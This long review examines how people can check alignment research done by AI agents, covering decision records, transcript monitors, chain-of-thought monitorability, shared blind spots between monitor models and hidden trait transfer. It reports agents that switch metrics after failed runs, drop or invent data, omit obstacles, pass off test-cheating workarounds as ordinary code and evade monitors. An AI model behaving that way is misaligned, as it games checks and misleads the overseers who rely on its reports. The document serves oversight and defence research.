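Even the six models together missed about one planted error in six. Pooling their comments also pools their false alarms, so the method that raises recall probably lowers precision somewhat. On a public version of OpenAIReview, users disliked 283 comments, and an AI judge classed 109 of these as false alarms.

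Precision is hard to measure because somebody has to decide which flags are wrong. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) uses 91 annotated errors in 83 papers and counts any other flag as a false alarm. Its authors think models are very unlikely to find real errors outside that list, but any error found that way would make precision look too low.

A checker's recall and precision can be used to estimate roughly how many errors it missed. If a checker with 60% recall and 83% precision raises 50 flags, about 42 of them are real errors. At 60% recall, that suggests a total of about 70 errors, of which the checker missed about 28. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to create their planted errors, and they warn that language models may find such errors easily.

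The researchers did not measure how many planted errors human reviewers would find, so their results don't show whether people or models find more. They did find that the two notice different things. In their comparison, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other questions about the paper as a whole, while models concentrated on technical details. In safety research, a mistake about the whole study can be the most damaging kind, as when every calculation is right but the benchmark doesn't capture how models actually deceive people. It would be unwise to rely on an AI reviewer to catch such mistakes just because it did well on planted technical errors.

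### What a reviewer can do

A useful start is to have the agent list its judgement calls, with the alternatives it rejected and the result each would have given. Bowkis and colleagues suggest something similar, requiring agents to point out important decisions so that people can review them more easily. In the earlier example, a training method reduced the rate of deceptive answers from 12% to 4%. With invented figures, the list might include these choices:

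| The agent's choice | Alternative | Result with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Count only false statements as deception | Also count misleading omissions | 19% falls to 14% |
| Report the best of three training runs | Report the average | 12% falls to 7% |
| Use a judge model from the same developer | Use one from another developer | 13% falls to 5% |

The method still helps under every alternative, but counting omissions as deception shrinks the reduction from two-thirds to about a quarter, so an expert should examine the definition of deception first. The list will leave out any choice that the agent did not notice making. A different model can write its own list from the code and logs, which should catch some of the missing choices, though it may overlook the same ones.

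Several experts can then judge the important choices separately. They should see the data before the agent's interpretation and write down their verdicts before talking to one another, so that a confident colleague or a persuasive write-up does not sway them all. The Delphi method, which Bowkis and colleagues mention, adds anonymous rounds in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. If the experts still disagree, the reviewer should treat the question as open. Experts who agree may still be making the same mistake, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better procedures for human judgement will be enough on their own.

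Experts can also record what they expect before they see the results. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, and seven of eleven wrongly expected them to cherry-pick results or run analyses until one looked significant. Without the written record, the team could easily have believed afterwards that they had expected the actual results all along.

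Replication tests whether a result depends on one agent's choices, provided the second team starts from the question rather than the first team's code. Even then, agreement can mislead. Kirgis and colleagues' second run used a model from another company and also ended with a negative finding. The two runs could be counted as independent failures to find a detector, but both agents' experiments were too weak to settle the question. Before counting a study as support, a reviewer should therefore ask whether it could have found the effect if it existed.

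A question that is too hard to judge as a whole may be easier to judge in parts. To assess whether a model is honest, a reviewer could check whether the scenarios were realistic, whether the judge model scored them correctly, and whether the training changed anything else. Some parts will still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting the question is worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true in alignment research. Small error rates also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten parts and reviewers judge each correctly 95% of the time, they have about a 60% chance of judging all ten correctly, assuming their mistakes are independent.

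Debate is another way to narrow what a person has to check. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. Each model has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge may need to examine only that step. This works best when one faulty step makes the whole argument fail, as in a proof. A safety assessment usually combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to do this when the errors in that evidence are correlated. Carlsmith also doubts that untrained online workers could judge new research in string theory, even after hearing AI models debate it. Until researchers have tested debate on similar questions with known answers, a reviewer can use it to find objections but should not treat the judge's verdict as conclusive.

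Reviewers can measure what share of errors they catch by asking someone else to plant known errors in the work they check. The errors should resemble the ones that matter, such as a benchmark that leaves out the most important form of deception. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of 713 planted errors, has good criteria to follow. Each error has to undermine a key claim of the paper it is planted in, be well defined and challenging, and leave no accidental trace that would make it easy to find. Whoever plants the errors must keep a list and remove every one before anybody uses the work.

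A small test gives only a rough estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate for such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought to plant. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that training concentrates errors where reviewers are weakest, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an agent's real errors than of planted ones. A high score is therefore only mild reassurance that reviewers will catch an agent's real errors, though a low score is still a clear warning.

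### Training agents on easier tasks

Reviewers would have fewer mistakes to catch if agents had better judgement. Developers can't reliably teach this by rewarding work that people approve of, so some hope to train agents on easier tasks and have the skill transfer. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, because they can score those predictions.

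The agent might learn what makes models honest and use this to design a good experiment. Or it might learn only how models behave in those evaluations, including any flaws the evaluations have. To find out which, researchers would have to judge the experiments it designs, but they used the easier task because they could not do this reliably.

Carlsmith suggests first testing transfer between difficulty levels that people can grade. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and see how it does on level 2. Success is some evidence that training on the lower levels will also help on level 3. But at level 3, people can no longer recognise a wrong answer. A model that has learned to produce whatever people approve of could do just as well on levels 1 and 2, then fail on level 3 without anyone noticing.

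Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this may not mean that broad training is enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train for it directly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were strong at engineering but had poor research judgement, which is also evidence against easy transfer.

### Carlsmith's hopeful case

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he expects automated empirical research to show which checking methods work for conceptual research. The target is also fairly modest, since the agents only need to match the best human experts, and people only need to evaluate work at that level.

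Many of the experiments he proposes use questions whose answers the researchers know but the people or models taking part do not. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the model to try to reproduce those results, with and without debate or some other aid, and the researchers would count how often they succeeded. For forecasting, the model could predict events from after its training data ended. In philosophy, researchers could write subtly bad arguments, find people who miss the flaws, and test whether AI help improves their judgement. Agents good at empirical research could run many such experiments and suggest new ones.

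The AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study offer limited support for the idea that models can judge research better than they can produce it. If they can, developers could use those judgements to train models to do better research. But both papers reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A fairer test would mix sound papers with flawed ones and measure how often the AI reviewer accepts the sound ones.

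Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, including some with tasks that only specialists can judge. The disagreement is about how far the results would apply to other fields. A method of checking could work well in string theory, where specialists know the answer, but fail when used to judge whether a much more capable model is deceptive, which nobody knows. Success in several unrelated fields would make that failure less likely but could not rule it out.

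Where people can't judge a result well enough, Carlsmith suggests that they also evaluate the process that produced it. A polished argument is weaker evidence when the agent can make bad work look good, so the reviewer also has to know how the agent behaves on work that people can check and what it did to produce this result.

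## What to record during the research, and who should review it

An agent might run 200 experiments over several days and describe five of them in its paper. A reader of the paper can't tell whether the other 195 failed, contradicted the conclusion or had nothing to do with it. To judge the process, a reviewer needs a record made during the work.

### What a finished paper leaves out

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which take a project from first idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task that neither system could have seen in training. A model had to decide whether a row of coloured shapes obeyed a hidden rule, such as having a particular colour in fourth place. They controlled the rules, data and difficulty, so they could tell when a system had made a poor choice.

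Neither system looked at the test data during training, but both sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data they had, without saying so in the paper. They also replaced metrics the user had specified, and the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones they used. Both favoured reporting experiments with strong test scores, even if the training or validation results were weak. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems picked metrics to make their results look better, but an arbitrary choice can mislead a reader just as much.

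The researchers then had a language model judge whether projects contained such flaws. When it saw only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

Both systems are from 2025, so the study is a poor guide to how often current agents make these mistakes. But newer models still leave things out of their reports. OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

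### What the record should hold

| Item | What to keep | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | The instructions and success criteria, dated before the first run | The agent answered an easier question |
| Every run | Settings, scores and the model's raw answers, including failed, stopped and repeated runs | The reported result was the luckiest of many |
| Metric | Each version, with the date of and reason for any change | The agent changed the measure until a method passed |
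| Data | Sources, filters, and which model wrote any synthetic text | Test questions leaked into training, or the agent dropped awkward examples |
| Code | The exact version behind each run | The paper describes a different method from the one that earned the score |
| Stated reasoning | What the agent wrote as it worked, unedited | The agent knew of a problem and did not report it |
| Decisions | The alternatives, the reason for the choice, and its foreseeable side effects | A choice that looked minor could harm the next model |

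Software can save most of this automatically, which is safer than relying on the agent to record it. The record should also include any notes that agents pass on to later sessions, because one wrong note could mislead every session that follows. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, started a fresh session for each method and relied on a memory file for what they had already tried.

The agent has to write the entries about decisions itself, and should do so before it sees the result. Suppose it removes all stories about deceitful AI from a training dataset. A foreseeable side effect is that the next model becomes worse at recognising deceit in others. If the agent records this, a reviewer can ask for a test that the people evaluating the next model might otherwise not think to run.

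An agent trying to mislead its reviewers could falsify its notes, so developers should store the record where agents can add entries but not change or delete existing ones.

### A sound report with a changed metric

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a model less sycophantic. The model answers 500 factual questions correctly, and a simulated user then insists on a wrong answer to each. The agent reports that the model gave in 24% of the time before its method was applied and 9% after. The code matches the description, and another team repeats the run and gets the same figures.

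The record, with invented figures, contains five runs and two metrics:

| Run | Original metric | New metric |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30% | 24% |
| 1 | 29% | 23% |
| 2 | 31% | 24% |
| 3 | 28% | 22% |
| 4 | 30% | 21% |
| 5 | 27% | 9% |

The original metric counted every case in which the model stopped defending the correct answer, including evasive replies such as "there are good arguments on both sides". After the fourth failed run, the agent began counting only cases in which the model adopted the user's wrong answer. On the original metric, the fifth method lowered the rate by 3 points, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. The difference between the two columns is the share of evasive replies, which tripled from 6% to 18%, so the method had mostly taught the model to be vague.

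The reviewer could work this out only because the record included the model's raw answers, which made it possible to score the fifth run on the original metric.

The agent may not have been dishonest. It might have argued, fairly, that the original metric penalised reasonable expressions of doubt. But it could have raised this before the first run, and it did so only after four failures. The reviewer should insist on seeing the results on both metrics and have a person read some of the evasive replies. An entry on side effects would also have helped, because the increase in evasive replies was foreseeable.

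### Reviewing long transcripts

The transcript of several days' work can be too long for an AI reviewer to read at once. One way around this is hierarchical review, where a model summarises each part and then judges the summaries together. Another is sequential review, where the model reads the parts in order and carries its notes forward. Chen and colleagues looked for cheating with a monitor that combined both methods to scan every transcript, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged transcript in full.

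Some errors can't be seen in any single part of a transcript. In the sycophancy example, the early and later parts would use different metrics, each sensible on its own, and only a reviewer who compared them would notice the problem. For each part, the AI reviewer should therefore list the question, metric, data and decisions in force at that point, with references to the original text. Whoever judges the whole transcript needs those lists, the agent's instructions and the final report, and must be able to reopen any part.

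The lists will still omit some details. If a reviewer can catch an error only by comparing details from two parts, and each list includes the relevant detail 90% of the time, the final reviewer will receive both details about 81% of the time.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI already reviews transcripts in layers. Probes check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. When a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This design works well for emergencies, but a change of metric may look like ordinary work at every layer,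 so reviewers of research have to look for it specifically.

### Estimating how many bad transcripts the monitor misses

Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts learn how many flags were false alarms. To estimate how many bad transcripts the monitor missed, they also have to read a random sample of the ones it did not flag. If 2 of 200 sampled transcripts are bad, about 1% of all unflagged transcripts may be bad, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.6%.

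Suppose a monitor flags 300 of 10,000 transcripts, and people confirm that 150 of those are bad. The table shows what two samples would imply about the other 9,700.

| Bad transcripts in the sample | Estimated number missed | Share of bad transcripts the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 200 | 97 (12 to 346) | 61% (30% to 93%) |
| 20 of 2,000 | 97 (59 to 149) | 61% (50% to 72%) |

The smaller sample is enough to reveal a terrible monitor, but it can't distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

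When a sample of n transcripts contains no bad ones, the true rate of bad transcripts could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, Chen and colleagues' monitor cleared 1,562 methods. If people read 200 of those and found no cheating, up to about 23 of the rest could still involve cheating.

These estimates assume that readers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only half, the estimated number missed should double. Mixing some unlabelled flagged transcripts into the sample helps keep readers from assuming that every transcript is clean. Reviewers should also estimate the rate separately for the highest-stakes work, because an overall miss rate of 1% could include a rate of 10% among the few transcripts in which agents designed a metric or a monitor.

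### How far to rely on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, in which they work through a problem before they act or answer. It may be the only part of the record that explains why an agent dropped a run. One of Chen and colleagues' agents, while resubmitting an unchanged method, wrote that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which an agent would be unlikely to say in its paper.

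*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers monitor models' chains of thought alongside other safety methods. It warns that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and that changes in how developers build models could make it less useful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) proposes tracking legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models did well on both at the time.

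A model's explanation can be readable and seem complete but still omit what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava suggests that this measure is too strict for some models, because a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it.

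In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced a broader set of tests. Each test asks whether a monitor can work out something about a model's behaviour, and there are three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and ask whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
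- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict a measurable fact about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement-learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability, though OpenAI cautioned that much larger runs might.

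Nine months later, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's at most reasoning lengths, even in tests where nobody encouraged the model to evade its monitor. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions generally did worse too, while monitors that saw only its actions did better.

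Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and more often almost none. When it reasoned at length, much but not all of the difference disappeared. In one set of health questions, the researchers' changes shifted Astra's answers, yet its reasoning justified those answers on grounds that appeared unrelated to the changes. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described workarounds that cheated the test as if they were ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called them ways around the rules. A research agent that described a convenient change of metric as a "refinement" would mislead a reviewer in the same way.

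Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. By September, Astra could follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, in 60.9% of cases when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1%. OpenAI says that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that told it to do so, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. This somewhat eases concern about misconduct, but it does not help a reviewer find an honest mistake in reasoning the model never wrote down.

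The causes of the increase in control are still uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's design lets it do part of its reasoning outside natural language, although OpenAI researchers said the company had limited this. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause the increase. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase control, while better pretraining and some design changes let models do more without written reasoning. The paper describes these measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

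A reviewer can still use the reasoning to find problems, but should be slow to conclude that there are none just because the reasoning doesn't mention any. Suppose 10% of transcripts contain an unreported shortcut. If agents mention these shortcuts in their reasoning 80% of the time, a transcript with no mention still has about a 2% chance of containing one. If they mention them only 25% of the time, the chance is almost 8%, not much lower than the original 10%.

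Reviewers can learn more from a model's reasoning by asking the model follow-up questions. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, researchers asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint. The answers alone helped a little, and the reasoning the models wrote before answering helped more. For important results, developers could also use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. OpenAI found that such a model could be easier to monitor, though slightly less capable.

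### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A monitor is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the researcher it is checking. To measure how far two models share mistakes, researchers start with how often both are right or both are wrong, then subtract the agreement they would expect by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would agree on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 94%, k is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7% of questions, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent.

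In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They then asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether the answers of 39 models were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since capable models resemble other capable models. But the link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

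In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%. Favouritism also occurred between models from different families, so using a judge from another company reduces the problem only if the two models make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading models were becoming more alike as the models improved. They used models that are now old and questions with known answers, so the bias could be larger or smaller when models judge research.

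In a more recent security simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots. That is a plausible explanation, but OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why detection fell, and the comparison did not include a monitor from another family. The reasoning may instead have made the violations sound justified, which could mislead any reader.

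It would be sensible to have one monitor read the code, data and actions without the agent's explanations, and another read everything. If either objects, a person should review the work.

### Choosing a monitor

| Monitor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Cannot have learned from research done after its training | Less capable, and shares much of the newer model's training |
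| Another developer's model | Different training, so probably fewer shared mistakes | May still share public data and assumptions, and needs access to confidential work |
| Human expert | Can question assumptions that all the models share | Slow, and can read only a small part of the record |
| Mixed panel | Catches errors that any one member would miss | Costs more and raises more false alarms |

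An older model is the easiest monitor for a developer to choose. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor in its standard tests of Astra. But OpenAI's 2025 study found that more capable models generally make better monitors, so the monitor should not be much less capable than the model doing the research.

Confidentiality makes it harder to use another developer's model. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A developer that doesn't want to share its records could download a competitor's open-weight model and run it on its own computers.

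The value of a second monitor depends on how often both monitors miss the same error. If each misses 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

If two monitors each miss 20% of errors, the share that both miss is 4% when their misses are independent (correlation r = 0), 12% when r = 0.5, and 20% when r = 1, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Developers can measure r with planted errors. For example, if each monitor misses 20 out of 100 planted errors and 12 of those are the same errors, r is 0.5. Developers should use r when choosing a pair, because two mediocre monitors with different weaknesses can catch more errors than two good ones with the same weakness.

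A panel also needs a rule for what happens when its members disagree. Suppose three independent monitors each miss 20% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones. If one flag is enough to send a transcript to a person, the panel misses only 0.8% of the bad transcripts but wrongly flags about 14% of the sound ones. If two flags are required, it misses about 10% and wrongly flags 0.7%. The 0.8% is a best case because it assumes the monitors make their mistakes independently. Developers can use the one-flag rule for work on metrics, monitors and training data, where the extra reading is worthwhile, and the two-flag rule for exploratory experiments.

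A reasonable panel for high-stakes work would have an older model, a model from another developer, and a person. The person would read the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. Without that sample, nobody would see the mistakes that both models make.

### When earlier automated research shaped the monitor

Suppose agents built a dataset last year to teach models honesty, but it mistakenly rewarded vague answers. The developer used it to train this year's research agent and monitor. The agent now proposes a sycophancy metric that ignores evasive replies, and the monitor approves the metric because it learned the same idea of honesty. Replacing the monitor with a newer model trained on the same dataset would not help.

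OpenAI's November study suggests that training on model-generated data can give models more control over their written reasoning. If so, a dataset from one round of automated research could also make the next round's transcripts less informative, even if every example in the dataset is correct.

Developers need a record for each monitor as well as for each research project. It should list the datasets, training methods and principles used to build the monitor, and mark which of them came from automated research. A reviewer can then see whether the monitor and the agent it monitors learned from the same source, and choose a different monitor if they did.

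When every available monitor has been through similar training, the developer could keep an older monitor unchanged, run it beside the new one on the same transcripts, and have people read the cases where the two disagree. Some disagreements will arise because the new monitor is better, so people have to judge each one on its merits. If the developer suspects a particular dataset, it can train a second copy of the monitor without that dataset and compare the two copies' verdicts. This would be expensive for a large model but practical for a small one.

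None of these monitors is completely independent. An old monitor becomes less able to follow the research as agents improve, and models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, some of which earlier models wrote. People read that text too, and increasingly use AI to help with reviews. So it is worth keeping a set of transcripts whose errors people found and documented without AI help, and testing each new monitor on them before it reviews any research. Agents should not see these transcripts or train on them, and people should add to the set whenever they find a new kind of error.

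## Testing whether a flaw has reached the next model

Some flaws will get past both the checks on a result and the review of how agents produced it. Developers can still find them in the successor model, but only if they have something to compare it with and some idea of what to look for.

OpenAI had to trace a harmless flaw of this kind through several models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff noticed, but the numbers did not look alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The cause was a reward for playful style, which scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited.

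The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks later training can spread such a habit, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised training. Staff removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause, and it had the habit too. People noticed this flaw because the word was odd. A slight tendency to overstate research results could spread the same way and would be much harder to notice.

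### Five routes into the next model

A research error can affect what a successor learns from, or how developers supervise and select it.

| Route | What the flaw might look like | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model picks up a habit that no single example shows | Train matched copies with and without the data |
| Training method | The model improves on the target failure but gets worse on another | Compare a wide range of behaviour before and after |
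| Written principles | The model follows the wording but defeats the purpose | Give it cases in which wording and purpose conflict |
| Evaluation used to choose among snapshots | The chosen snapshot is good at passing that evaluation and little else | Rescore the rejected snapshots with a different evaluation |
| Monitor used during training | Bad behaviour takes forms that the monitor misses | Have a monitor that played no part in training read the same transcripts |

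Developers can test written principles with little effort by putting them in a prompt before training a model on them. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic on a customer-service test in which the policy ruled out direct modifications and Claude found an indirect way to get the customer the same result. Claude stopped doing this when the policy's stated intent was to prevent any path to modification. A model may apply a principle differently after learning it in training than when reading it in a prompt, so the developer should repeat the test after training.

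Flaws in the evaluation are easy to overlook because they leave no trace in the training data. Suppose one snapshot deceives users in 3% of conversations, both in use and in testing. Another deceives them in 5% but recognises most tests, so its measured rate is 1%. The developer picks the second snapshot for release. Comparing models trained with and without some dataset would not explain why the released model deceives people more than expected. A different evaluation might reverse the ranking, but the developer can check this only if it has kept the rejected snapshot.

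A monitor can cause a similar problem if developers use its verdicts as a reward. For example, it might penalise false statements but not misleading omissions. If the share of transcripts it flags falls from 8% to 1% during training, while the share flagged by a separate monitor falls only from 8% to 6%, the model has mostly learned to avoid what the first monitor detects.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and the Opus 4.8 snapshot

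In the closest thing to a real case of automated research shaping a stronger successor, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write alignment data for an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the snapshot 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. The snapshot had already received some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's alignment training.

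Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. Petri, the automated auditing tool, scored the results on ten alignment failures together. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened any of the ten, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. The winning dataset had about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap between the snapshot's score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

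This took very little data. Chen and colleagues point out that Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used roughly 300,000 preference pairs for its alignment, and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the production procedure has to prepare a model for everything its users might do, while Sonnet 5 only had to improve ten measured behaviours.

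The trial also used Petri both to guide the search and to score the winner. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues reserved Petri for the final test, which they could not do here. The 65% is therefore the best of more than 50 results on a test the agent was trying to pass, and probably includes some luck. An audit with different scenarios and a different judge model would better show how much the snapshot's behaviour had improved.

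Petri can also be wrong about the direction of a change. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the released model's system card, reports that the model mentioned it might be in a test more often than its recent predecessors did. Petri's data showed the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. If a developer relied on Petri's measure to reject solutions that increase test awareness, it could end up accepting them.

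As in their main experiments, the researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive further training. The trial also does not show whether the agent's data changed anything they did not measure.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A dataset can change a model in ways that people can't detect by reading the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the sequences. After training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

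van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the effect. In one extension, the teacher admired a politician. A student based on the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on a Trump-admiring teacher's numbers, but in about 0.06% after training on an ordinary model's numbers. The data gave almost nothing away. When the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

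Traits more serious than odd preferences can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a teacher model so that it always tried to cheat in a chess game it could not win honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training and at most 7.3% for students of an unaltered teacher or randomly altered teachers. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student did this for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names, so a test that used only male names would have missed the trait.

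There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is strong in real development. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models. Dubiński and colleagues' students all used LoRA, so their results do not show whether the effect occurs without it. Nief and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

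The effect also seems to require a shared starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls passed between copies of the same base model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. If Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 have different base models, these experiments give little reason to expect hidden transfer between them. Transfer is more plausible when an earlier snapshot of a model writes data for a later one.

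These conditions affect how a developer should test a dataset:

- The test model should have the same base as the successor. A small, unrelated model might show no effect even if the successor would.
- Testers should use the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) that people will use in practice. One of Nief and colleagues' students mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when they tested it with the system prompt from its training, but in only 13% when they left the prompt out.
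- The tests should cover more than the trait the developer suspects. In experiments with favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student's liking for a different colour could rise more than its liking for the teacher's.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways of preventing the transfer also work only if the developer already knows which trait to prevent. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, see some promise in examining gradients, the adjustments that each example would make to a model's parameters. In their experiments, the gradients from a teacher's data correlated with the alteration they had made to the teacher. An auditor would not normally know what alteration to look for, so for now it is safer to test the trained model than to rely on inspecting its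 training data.

### Methods that fix one flaw and strengthen another

A training method can also do harm when nothing is wrong with the data. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, or across repeated attempts at the same one, but those answers can all be wrong. The method is attractive for automated research because it mostly uses the model's own outputs and so needs few human labels.

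In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 model organisms. Each had one of four deliberate flaws, such as agreeing with users who gave wrong answers to simple arithmetic problems. The table shows how often consistency training reduced each flaw.

| Flaw | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehaviour after training on a narrow bad habit | 72% |
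| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

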